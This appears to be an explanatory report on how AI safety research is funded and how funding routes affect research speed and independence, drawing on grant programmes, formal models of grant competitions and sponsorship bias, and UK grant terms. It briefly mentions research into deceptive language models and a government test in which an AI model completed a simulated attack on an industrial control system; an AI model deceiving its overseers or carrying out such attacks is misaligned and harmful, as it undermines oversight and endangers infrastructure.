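# How AI safety research is funded: effects on speed and independence

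## The funding routes, and what speed and independence mean

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody gave it. Some researchers work on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, study how neural networks work internally, or examine how hospitals and power grids might fail once they depend on AI. Many of these researchers draw salaries from AI companies. Those in universities, nonprofits and small firms mostly need grants, which come from governments, philanthropists and the same AI companies whose products they examine.

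This arrangement raises worries about speed and independence. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, expected in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that companies might release a new most-capable AI system several times in 2025, only weeks or months apart. A grant that takes a year to arrive may pay for the study of a model that hardly anyone still uses. Independence is a worry because a company that sells AI models has a stake in what a safety study finds, and philanthropists and ministries have views of their own.

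### How a grant works

Most grants start with a call, in which the funder publishes a topic, a deadline and a maximum sum, and invites proposals. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, ran such a call for AI safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) covers the whole path from call to final report.

NSF posted the call on 27 February 2023, with one deadline that May and another the following January. Only institutions could apply, on behalf of their researchers. Each team had up to 15 pages to define "safe" for its system and explain how it would show that the system met that standard. For each proposal, an NSF programme officer picks outside experts, usually three to ten, to carry out peer review by rating the proposal and writing comments. The officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division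 director, who decides. A separate grants office then checks the budget and the legal side, and only that office can commit money. If a professor hires someone after an encouraging phone call from the programme officer, she does so at her own risk.

An NSF award goes to the university, which employs the staff and pays the expenses. The lead researcher reports every year and files a final report and a short public summary within 120 days of the end of the grant. If she is late, NSF delays her next instalment and any other proposal she has pending.

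Many funders ask for a short expression of interest before a full proposal, so that weak candidates do not waste weeks writing one. Open Philanthropy asked for 300 words. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses two stages in its Challenge Fund, which awards grants of £50,000 to £200,000. According to the institute's *Grants*, applicants who pass the first stage work with a "research sponsor" from the institute to refine the full proposal before the institute judges it.

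### The four routes

A funding route is how money gets from a funder to a researcher, including who picks the projects and on what terms. Four routes matter here.

In a funding consortium, several funders support one programme with a single application process. The largest example is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute leads. It started with a little over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and its launch advisers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a researcher at Google DeepMind. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists sixteen backers, including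 Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropies and the British, Canadian and Australian governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes a smaller consortium in *AI Safety Fund*. The four companies backed the fund in 2023, together with donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Eleven grantees shared more than $5 million in its second round, according to the Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

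In an industry partnership, one AI company supports outside researchers itself, in cash or in kind, rather than through a pooled fund. OpenAI gave mostly cash through its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme announced in December 2023 with backing from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Smaller offers are more commonly in kind, such as computing credits, access to a model, or hours of a company engineer's time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits on Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Recipients can spend such credits only on the donor's product, not on salaries.

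Council grants come from public research agencies after peer review. In Britain the relevant agency is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Applicants may propose anything within EPSRC's remit at any time, and UKRI's *Standard research* sets no limit on the value of a grant. AI safety has no reserved share of this money, so a proposal on deceptive language models competes with proposals on batteries and bridges. According to UKRI's *EPSRC new investigator award*, EPSRC pays only 80% of a project's full cost for first-time project leads and leaves the rest to the university. UKRI has budgeted £815 million for applicant-led grants across all its councils in 2026–27.

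A philanthropic grant comes from a foundation or a wealthy donor, and the funder's staff usually decide who gets it. The main example is Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals. Its staff listed 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. They promised to reply to each expression of interest within two weeks.

Real programmes mix these routes. The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants are a ring-fenced fund, reserved for work on protecting infrastructure and institutions that use AI. The AI Security Institute owned the programme, but EPSRC and its sister agency Innovate UK ran the review. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute then chose the final 20 itself. In NSF's programme, by contrast, Open Philanthropy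 recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which chose the projects. Whether money comes from government or philanthropy is therefore a poor guide to who decides how it is spent.

The table gives the programmes that recur in the evidence.

| Programme | Route | Who pays | Size | Years | Single grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | Consortium | Governments, AI companies, philanthropies, investors | Over £27M in the first round | From 2025 | £50,000–£1M | AI Security Institute |
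| AI Safety Fund | Consortium | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | Over $10M | From 2023 | Over $450,000 on average in the second round | Frontier Model Forum; Frontier Model Forum |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Council grant, ring-fenced, with philanthropic money | NSF, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | $20M planned | 2023–24 | Up to $800,000, or up to $1.5M for larger projects | NSF |
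| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Council-run review for a government institute, ring-fenced | UK government | 20 grants, so at most £4M | 2024–25 | Up to £200,000 | AI Security Institute |
| Ordinary EPSRC grants | Council grant | UK government | Part of UKRI's £815M for all subjects | Permanent | No limit | UKRI; UKRI |
| Ordinary NSF grants | Council grant | US government | All subjects | Permanent | Varies by call | NSF |
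| Superalignment Fast Grants | Industry partnership | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10M | 2023–24 | $100,000–$2M | OpenAI |
| Tinker research credits | Industry partnership, in kind | Thinking Machines Lab | Credits only | 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Coefficient Giving's technical call | Philanthropic grant | Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy | About $40M | 2025 | $50,000–$5M | Open Philanthropy |

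### The parts of speed

Funders who talk about speed usually mean decision time, the period between the application deadline and the applicant learning the result. The researcher's wait starts before the deadline and continues after the decision.

Applicants must first wait for a call to open. The Alignment Project took applications for six weeks in the summer of 2025 and closed on 10 September, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. In March 2026 the institute expected to reopen applications that summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August it had changed its notice to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Someone who had a good idea in October 2025 would therefore wait well over a year for another chance at this fund, however quickly it reviews applications.

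Councils that take applications all year remove most or all of this wait. UKRI is moving its applicant-led schemes to an "always open" system because fixed deadlines brought applications in surges and made it harder to find reviewers, as it explains in *Pauses to funding opportunities* (2026). To make the change, it had to pause applications to some medical and biological schemes, but it had reopened them all by August 2026. Applicants to an always-open scheme may still wait for a panel to meet. EPSRC, for example, groups applications into batches and sends those with enough support from reviewers to the next suitable panel.

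Decision times are hard to compare because funders start and stop counting at different points. NSF aims to tell applicants within six months whether it will decline their proposals or recommend them for funding. It counts from the deadline to the division director's action, which comes before the grants office begins its checks. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide roughly two months after the application, but it also made payment conditional on legal checks, so neither funder's target is a deadline for payment.

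Payment and hiring add further delays. When the AI Security Institute opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, it planned to pay grantees only after they had finished their projects. Applicants objected, and three months later, in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears. That helps, but grantees must still spend the money before they are reimbursed. A large university can easily cover a few months of salaries, but a nonprofit with three employees may not be able to. A grant for a postdoctoral researcher also produces no research until somebody has accepted the job, left the old one and perhaps obtained a visa, and no funder's published timeline includes that period. Grants for computing or model access avoid the hiring delay, and Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of those faster as well.

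Time to money, which runs from the opening of a call to the first payment, covers more of the delay than decision time does. It still excludes the wait for a call to open and the time spent hiring after that payment.

### Where a funder can act on the research

Independence here means researchers' freedom from the funder, and it can fail at five separate points.

1. The question. A funder who lists topics shifts what people propose. Open Philanthropy put stars on the areas it most wanted and daggers on those where it would set a high bar, and its staff admitted that the list leaned towards subjects their own evaluators knew.
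2. The selection. Somebody chooses the winners, and it matters whether that person works for the donor. NSF kept the award decisions in its own hands and let Open Philanthropy observe the review and read the anonymous reports. The AI Safety Fund went the other way, though not by design. A separate body, the Meridian Institute, administered it independently at the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, and the companies' own industry body took over.
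3. The conduct of the work. A funder can attend meetings, set milestones, supply the model under study or withdraw access to it. Challenge Fund grantees report against performance measures and meet the institute regularly.
4. Publication. A funder can ask to see a paper before it appears, delay it or forbid it. A milder demand is acknowledgement: NSF required grantees to name Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, in their papers. This protects readers, since they can see who paid.
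5. Renewal. Researchers on short grants need the next one. In C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice on a University of Cambridge site, the institute offered its systemic safety grants for 12 months and held out the prospect of larger awards in later rounds.

Renewal is the hardest of these to police, because the funder doesn't have to do anything. A researcher who hopes for a second grant can guess what would please the donor and drop an awkward experiment without telling anyone. In the NSF programme, for example, Open Philanthropy had no vote on the awards, but NSF shared the annual and final reports with it, and it was one of the most likely future funders of the same researchers. Nothing about this arrangement is improper, and there is no sign that it led anyone to change or withhold results, but it gave researchers an incentive to please Open Philanthropy.

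Speed and independence can also conflict within a single step. A research sponsor who helps an applicant rewrite a proposal may save a month of back-and-forth and improve the project, but also brings the funder's preferences into the research question before any outside expert has seen it, if one ever does.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Neither speed nor independence has a single measure in AI safety research. There are several kinds of evidence, and most are relevant to only one or two of the points above.

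A fund's published rules set out what the funder may do, but not what it actually does. A company with a veto over publication might never use it, and one without a veto might still get its way informally. Individual cases provide some evidence, because emails and testimony can show exactly how a funder put pressure on researchers. But outsiders mostly hear about the cases in which somebody complained, so nobody can use them to estimate how often funders interfere.

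Administrative records, which include deadlines, award dates and payments, are the best source on decision time. They cover only people who applied, so they miss researchers who found no open call and did something else. Experiments with grant selection provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. In a partial lottery, for instance, a funder draws at random among the proposals that reviewers rate good enough to fund, which allows a fair comparison of winners and losers. But these experiments concern how funders choose, and provide little evidence about what happens to a paper three years later.

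Statistical studies of sponsorship compare the findings of studies with different backers. They can reveal sponsorship bias, a tendency for results to favour whoever paid, but are less able to show its cause. Suppose a company funds ten groups that already believe in its preferred safety method and turns down ten that doubt it. Even if every group reports honestly and no one at the company touches a draft, the published literature will still favour that method. This is a selection effect, and an investigator who interviewed all ten funded groups would find no interference. Formal models can show under what assumptions such a bias arises and how it grows, but they can't measure its actual size. Grant databases show who paid whom, but they rarely list the rejected proposals an investigator would need, and they tend to omit computing credits and company salaries.

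Much of the experimental and statistical evidence on the effects of funding comes from medicine and other sciences, and it applies less strongly to AI safety research. The sponsor of a drug trial clearly wants the drug to beat the placebo. A paper on the inner workings of a language model seldom has a result that so clearly favors its funder, and an AI company might even welcome an alarming result about a rival's model.

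## What formal models predict about speed and bias

Suppose 100 AI safety researchers each spend three weeks applying to a fund that makes ten awards, and each award pays for one person's work for a year. The applicants spend 300 weeks in total, including 270 by people who get nothing, and the fund pays for 520 weeks of research. If the fund could afford only five awards and the same people applied, they would still spend 300 weeks on applications, but the fund would pay for only 260 weeks of research. The field would do better if the fund chose five researchers at random, without applications.

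These numbers are invented, and the three weeks is a fixed assumption. Real applicants decide how hard to work on a proposal based on what they could win and how many others are competing for it.

### The cost of competing

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modeled the choices of funding applicants. Each researcher in the model has an idea whose scientific value the funder can't observe, so the funder ranks the proposals and pays for the top ones. Researchers find it easier to write a strong proposal about a good idea than about a poor one, so the ranking helps the funder find good ideas. Writing proposals takes time away from research, though it partly makes up for this by sharpening the researcher's idea.

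Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers never make mistakes and the funder can pay for the best 15% of ideas. Researchers above the cut-off must write proposals so strong that those below it won't find them worth matching. For a researcher exactly at the cut-off, meeting that standard takes away as much science as the grant would add. Researchers with better ideas meet the same standard with less effort and gain more from the grant, and their net gain is the programme's whole benefit to science. As grants become scarcer, the cut-off rises, the winners bunch together just above it, and the net gain shrinks. With a single grant for a very large field, the net gain vanishes, and science is no better off than if the funder had paid nobody.

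Gross and Bergstrom's formula, with their baseline numbers and perfect reviewers, implies that proposal writing uses up about 58% of the value of the funded research when the funder can support 45% of researchers, and about 78% when it can support 15%. They chose the baseline numbers for illustration, not from data, so the direction of the effect matters more than the percentages. Competition in AI safety can be stiffer than in either case. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) funded fewer than 7% of the applications for its Systemic AI Safety Grants.

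Real reviewers make mistakes, and in this model that helps. If a panel can't tell a very good proposal from an excellent one, the best applicants have less reason to keep polishing. Private rewards from a grant, such as promotion or prestige, have the opposite effect. Researchers give up research time to win them, but the funder gets no better projects as a result. If this motive is strong enough and awards are few enough, the whole programme leaves science worse off. At a small safety nonprofit, the private reward may be the applicant's own salary, which gives them a strong incentive to spend more time on the proposal.

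A short first stage saves time only if finalists don't respond by working much longer on their proposals. Suppose all 100 researchers in the invented case spend half a week on an expression of interest, and the fund invites 25 of them to spend three weeks on a full proposal. The total drops from 300 weeks to 125. But each finalist now has a 40% chance of winning instead of 10%, and so has more reason to work on the proposal. If finalists spend ten weeks each, the total returns to 300. If their effort grows in proportion to their odds, they spend twelve weeks each and the total reaches 350. The easy first stage may also attract people who would never have written a 15-page proposal.

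Gross and Bergstrom describe two cases, both from outside AI safety, in which simplifying applications did little or nothing to reduce applicants' work. In 2012 two biology divisions of the NSF replaced two single-stage competitions a year with one two-stage competition, partly to reduce the workload. Applicants' total workload hardly fell, and the divisions later abandoned the format. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application for project grants, and researchers spent more time on it. Gross and Bergstrom call these cases anecdotes, but both fit their prediction that effort depends on the value and number of awards, not on the form of the application.

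A funder could cap the effort directly by setting the second deadline two weeks after the invitation. Many of the full proposals would then look about equally good, and luck would decide between them. Gross and Bergstrom suggest making this explicit with a partial lottery. If 45% of applicants qualify for the draw, the programme is as efficient as a competition that funds 45%, however few awards it makes, because people put less work into qualifying for a draw than into winning a grant. The drawback is that the funded projects are weaker on average. Only trials can show whether applicants behave this way. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports a lower estimated cost for one German programme.

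The model has weaknesses that matter for AI safety. It describes long-standing competitions, where researchers have learned what it takes to win, while many safety funds have held only one or two rounds. It leaves out the time of reviewers and administrators. It also converts time and money into the same unit, scientific progress, but a grant that pays for a large amount of computing may allow an experiment that no amount of extra time would. Such a grant could be worth 300 weeks of writing.

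Pooling funds saves applicants more time when they can't reuse their proposals. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* likens grant-seeking to the prisoner's dilemma: each researcher does best by sending out as many proposals as possible, though everyone would have more time if everyone sent fewer. Suppose three separate funders offered the ten awards between them, and each required its own three-week proposal from all 100 researchers. Applicants would spend 900 weeks writing, against 300 for a pooled fund with one form. If they could send the same text to all three funders, pooling would save them very little time. Gross and Bergstrom treat several funders as roughly equivalent to one funder with a higher success rate. Pooling also removes a safeguard, because a good proposal that one of three separate panels misjudges has two more chances.

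### The cost of waiting

Gross and Bergstrom count effort but not calendar time. A six-month delay does little harm to a proposal in number theory, but it may make a proposal to test current AI models much less valuable. Recent measurements of AI progress allow a rough estimate of that loss.

Evaluators often track AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by how long they take a person. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months, down from an earlier seven. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. Anthropic was describing its own products, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI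 models, similarly estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software work, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. For a narrower set of hacking tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a February estimate of 4.7 months.

To find how much task length grows during a wait, divide the wait by the doubling time and raise two to that power.

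| Wait | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 14 times | 4.8 times |

At the four-month rate, a six-month wait spans one and a half doublings. If a team designed its experiments around two-hour tasks because those were the limit when it applied, the newest models could handle tasks of more than five and a half hours by the time it started work.

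AISI's own estimates went out of date about as fast. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and then two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than both trends predicted. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. A paper that said AI could not complete this attack would have been out of date as soon as AISI ran that test.

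Longer tasks don't translate directly into lost research value, so we assume that the part of a project that depends on today's models loses half its value each time task length doubles. We also assume that this part makes up 90% of the value of a project that tests current models and 10% of the value of a theoretical project. The table shows how much value is left after a wait if task length doubles every four months.

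| Project | After 2 months | After 6 months | Improvement needed to justify the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of current models | 74% | 42% | 76% |
| Theory | 97% | 94% | 4% |

The last column compares a funder that decides in six months with one that decides in two. Four more months of review might well help a funder choose theoretical projects that are 4% better, but it seems very unlikely to help it choose model tests that are 76% better.

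The percentages are guesses, and the labels can mislead. A testing team can rerun reusable software on next year's models, which preserves much of the value of its work. A theory of why a certain training method produces deceptive behaviour soon becomes outdated if companies stop using the method. Waiting can even help, because some problems appear only in more capable models, and newer models write better code for experiments.

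Another problem with treating theory as safe to delay is that a proof can arrive too late to be useful, even though it stays valid. If developers need a method before they build a certain kind of system, a six-month funding delay leaves researchers six months less to find it.

If every backer of a pooled fund wants to approve every award, the fund moves at the pace of the slowest backer. Backers can avoid this by agreeing on a budget and a panel in advance and leaving the decisions to the panel. The calculation also suggests two timetables within a fund, with the faster one for tests of current models.

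### Who should control the work

A quick decision can still come with close supervision, and economic models of research can help explain when that supervision is worthwhile. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models research as a chain of stages, all of which must succeed before there is a product to sell. At each stage, scientists can follow a practical strategy, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative that does nothing for the current project but that they may enjoy more. A firm can order its scientists to follow the practical strategy, while the model defines a university as an institution that can't. Scientists dislike giving up this choice, so firms have to pay them more.

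A firm gains from directing a scientist's work, rather than letting her choose, when *pX* is greater than *z*. Here *p* is the chance that practical work succeeds, *X* is the value of reaching the next stage, and *z* is the extra pay she needs to do work she would rather not do. The firm's orders change what she does only when she would not have chosen the practical work herself. In those cases, the firm gains *pX* on average and pays her *z* in compensation.

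Completing a stage of research is worth less at the start of a long chain than at the end. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that needs ten successful stages and will then be worth $10 billion. At the last stage, wages are trivial next to the prize, and the owner mainly wants every scientist working on the task. At the first stage, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, success is worth only about $10 million. It then matters much more whether scientists are paid $200,000 each to work under direction or $100,000 each to work freely. In this model, it's therefore best to leave scientists free early on and direct them later, never the reverse.

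A firm that takes control of research too soon can lower the chance of success as well as raise the wage bill. In a numerical example with eight stages, the best plan leaves the first three to academics and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the success rate drops to 4.4%. The firm has to pay more for each scientist, so it hires only about two for the second stage, and they have a 20% chance of completing it, compared with 50% for academics. The example assumes academic labour is free, which favours the university.

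Aghion and colleagues then allow the alternative strategy to start entirely new lines of research. A firm ignores these if they are too far from a payoff, which is a reason to leave scientists in charge for longer. In AI safety, work on what it would mean for a language model to be honest looks like early-stage research. Checking before a release whether a particular filter blocks requests for help with weapons looks like late-stage work, and the developer may reasonably specify what it wants tested.

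But the model fits AI safety research only loosely. *X* is money that the owner of the research will collect, whereas the main benefit of safety research is preventing harm, mostly to people who never paid for the work. A company that directs researchers towards its own highest payoff may therefore direct them away from the most useful question. The evidence that scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom also comes from another field. Aghion and colleagues cite Stern's study of job offers to new biology PhDs, which suggested a pay difference of roughly 20–30%. AI companies can offer computing power and access to unreleased models on top of salary, so a researcher who wants to run large experiments may feel freer inside a company than in a university that can't afford them.

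The academics in the model also have a security that researchers on short, renewable grants lack. A funder that wants the benefits of academic freedom has to commit to it, for example with longer grants and written limits on its powers.

Having several funders may loosen control over researchers. In an extension of the model, a manager can direct scientists only after working to learn what they are doing, and she works harder at this when she has more to gain. If a fund has four equal backers and each counts only its own quarter of the benefit, each has a quarter of a sole funder's incentive to look closely, so the researchers keep more of their freedom. They lose this protection if the backers leave supervision to one well-staffed body. In the Alignment Project, which AISI leads, the other backers' inattention would protect researchers only to the extent that AISI also left them alone.

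### Bias without interference

In Aghion and colleagues' model, a funder may direct researchers to the wrong problem, but nobody disputes whether they solved it. In safety research, however, two competent groups can test the same system and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

Suppose 100 groups each run one test a year for a hazard that is present. Fifty use a method that detects it 60% of the time, and fifty use one that detects it 30% of the time. Together they detect the hazard in 45 of 100 tests. If a funder then doubles the output of the groups with the weaker method, the field runs 150 tests and detects the hazard in 60, so the detection rate falls from 45% to 40%. Although nobody has altered a finding and the field reports more detections, someone who averages the published results will conclude that the systems are safer than they are.

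The effect grows if newcomers copy the methods they see most often. Two thirds of the tests now use the weaker method. If the same share of the next generation of groups adopts it, and the funder keeps doubling those groups' output, the detection rate falls to 36%, and a generation later to 33%.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) found the same mechanism in a richer simulation. Twenty researchers compare two treatments that actually succeed 50% and 45% of the time. Each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 experiments on the treatment she currently thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and her neighbours'. Researchers judge success in different ways, and some use methods that make the worse treatment look good. A company pays those researchers to run 20 or 100 extra experiments a round. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a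 newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.

In Holman and Bruner's model, even modest company funding made a group of researchers much less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding made the problem worse. In the model, money could not affect the researchers' beliefs or their choice of experiments, which rules out corruption as the cause. The funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no variety of methods to choose from.

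Their real example comes from heart medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure, and those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he took the companies' money. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

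The companies' preferred method was also the faster one. A safety funder with no commercial interest could create a similar bias by favouring groups that could report within a year. A quick benchmark would then crowd out slower studies of how people use a system, even if the benchmark measured nothing important.

One objection to Holman and Bruner's model is that the company knows in advance which researchers will produce results it likes. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, removed that knowledge. Their simulated company funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they find and becomes more likely to fund those with favourable results. Over 400 rounds it could still keep the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and it did so more easily when their methods varied more. However, the company had to make half of its choices at random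 to learn, and it could fund as many scientists as it liked. A real company with a fixed budget might learn more slowly or give up.

Measured results in medicine tend to favour sponsors, but it is less clear what an AI company would select for. It may prefer a test that rarely raises an alarm, or want to find hazards before its customers do. Groups can also check their methods by running them on the same model with a planted hazard. If everyone knew that one method caught 60% of hazards and the other 30%, they could correct for the difference. The bias lasts only while researchers disagree in good faith about which method is better, as the cardiologists did for years. Several researchers with industry funding later played leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs.

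More money from an independent source does not automatically help. Suppose a second funder in the invented case can pay for 50 more tests. If it rewards productivity, the money goes to the groups whose output the first funder has already doubled, and the detection rate falls again, from 40% to 37.5%. If it spreads them evenly over all 100 groups, the rate rises to about 41%. Similarly, Holman and Bruner found that an independent agency made the bias worse when it funded the most productive researchers, but reduced the bias when it ignored company-funded work in judging productivity.

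That remedy requires the agency to know who paid for what, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that researchers disclose enough. They added a second funder that chose scientists at random and so did not need this information. In most of those simulations the scientists still reached the right answer, but more slowly than with random funding alone, and sometimes they never reached it. A partial lottery would be less protective than this random funder if its organisers used publication counts to decide who qualified, because scientists the company favours would be more likely to enter the draw.

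Pooling money from several companies reduces this bias only if the companies want different things. If four companies favour four different methods for unrelated reasons, their preferences may roughly cancel. If all four sell AI models and prefer tests that seldom raise an alarm, the pooled fund will have the same bias as a single company's money, and readers will find it harder to trace. An independent panel can keep the companies out of funding decisions, but it also has to avoid relying on publication records that the companies' earlier grants and computing credits helped to build.

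## What the funds' own rules let funders do

The Alignment Project's backers have a say in selecting which researchers receive funding. When a study is funded, the researcher's university or other employer signs a grant agreement with whichever backer is paying, and terms may vary between backers.

### How the Alignment Project picks its projects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites proposals on ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI. AISI especially welcomes those that fit its published priorities but also considers others. Applicants begin with an expression of interest that describes their project in at most 500 words. The guidance asks for work that is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, from a team likely to deliver it. To meet the "actionable" criterion, applicants should consider how their work fits the needs of industry or regulators. This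 criterion may count against someone who wants to argue that a popular approach to alignment can't work, even though AISI told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits.

Each shortlisted applicant gets a research sponsor from AISI, who spends three or four weeks helping with the project's scope, methods and budget. A panel then assesses the finished applications, and a selection board makes the final decision. AISI keeps sponsors off the panel so that they can't argue for proposals they helped to write.

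According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsors also review the expressions of interest. If they dislike a line of research, the panel may never see a proposal for it, and rejected applicants get no individual feedback that might reveal the pattern. AISI promised that the panel would be independent of the sponsors, but not that its members would come from outside the institute. On the other hand, the fund wants ideas from people who have never worked on alignment, such as cryptographers, and they probably need guidance.

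The backers can also score applications by their own criteria. In a coalition of sixteen, this gives an unusual proposal several chances, but a proposal the panel likes may have to suit a particular backer before anyone pays for it. Some of the money is restricted from the start. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, for example, promised up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that handles the contribution. A Canadian project could therefore win funding ahead of a British one with a higher score. That restriction is public and has no obvious effect on anyone's findings, but it means the fund doesn't pay for projects strictly in order of merit.

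### Money that arrives after the ranking

OpenAI joined the coalition later than most. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) had no influence on the selection process and would only fund additional projects that had already passed review.

A late donation can fund more projects without changing any proposal's rank or taking away anyone's grant. Suppose a panel has ranked 100 proposals and has enough money for the best 48. If a new donor then pays for 12 more, the fund can also support numbers 49 to 60. These numbers are invented, but the scale is about right. The first round awarded a little over £27 million to a little over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 average projects.

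The dates fit OpenAI's account. Applications closed in September 2025, AISI planned to announce its decisions that November, and AISI did not name OpenAI as a backer in its guidance to applicants. It did name Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, which had joined before anyone applied, so the argument from timing doesn't apply to them.

Even with a fixed ranking, a late donor could have some influence. If it saw the list before committing, it could give money only when the next dozen projects suited it. It could also choose which of the successful projects to pay for. That would leave the list of winners unchanged but affect which researchers depended on that donor for their next grant. If several backers scored the applications differently, there may have been no single ranking to extend.

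There is no evidence that OpenAI did any of this. But its statement omits the panel's ranking, the date OpenAI committed the money, and its agreement with AISI or with Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit that helps administer the grant, so outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's word. AISI could let them check by publishing the ranking, with dates but without the names of rejected applicants, and showing which backer paid for each project.

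The next round is harder to protect because OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, which gives AISI a reason to keep the company happy if it wants a second contribution. Late payment does not remove this incentive, and AISI writes the list of priorities.

OpenAI also said that AI companies are best placed to study problems that require the newest models and a great deal of computing, while independent teams can explore ideas outside any one company's plans. It listed complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the fund's subjects. A theorem in complexity theory is unlikely to embarrass OpenAI, so the company has little reason to interfere with such work, but funding it also pays for little outside scrutiny of OpenAI's products.

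### What the government can do after the award

When the British government funds a project, the contract is with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that AISI belongs to. DSIT has published an example of its grant agreement and doesn't normally negotiate the terms.

Under the agreement, the grantee may not change the project on its own, but DSIT may change the project's scope or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice. DSIT reviews each project monthly. After a review, it can redefine the measures of success, order the grantee to fix problems, or end the grant.

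Either side can also end the agreement without giving a reason. The covering letter cuts the notice period from the three months in DSIT's standard terms to 30 working days, or about six weeks. If DSIT ends the agreement, it does not pay the costs of laying off staff. DSIT loses little by leaving, whereas a university may have hired someone for the project. In Aghion and colleagues' model, academic freedom depends on the funder's commitment, and a grant that the funder can cancel at six weeks' notice is a weak commitment.

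If DSIT finds that the grantee has defaulted, it can also stop paying and demand back some or all of the money it has already paid. Some grounds for default are ordinary, such as bribery or a misleading application. But the grantee also defaults if any of its directors or employees "otherwise brings the Authority into disrepute", where "the Authority" means DSIT. The grantee is the whole university, so this covers people who have never heard of the project. On a literal reading, it could also cover a funded researcher who shows that the government's own safety tests missed a serious hazard.

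DSIT is unlikely to use the clause that way. The wording looks like a general government template, and DSIT must give the grantee a chance to fix the problem if DSIT thinks it can be fixed. The published example is also unfinished. On the page that lists the defaults, someone asks a colleague in a margin note whether the text needs changing. Still, a cautious university lawyer has to advise on what the clause allows, rather than on what DSIT would probably do. DSIT could remove the worry by adding one sentence stating that honest research findings never count as bringing it into disrepute.

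DSIT can also limit a project's other funding. AISI told applicants that they could combine its money with other funding if they declared it, but the agreement lets DSIT refuse outside contributions to the funded project at its sole discretion, and the grantee must then turn them down. This restricts researchers, but it could also protect them. For example, DSIT could block an AI company's offer to pay for half of a study of the company's own model.

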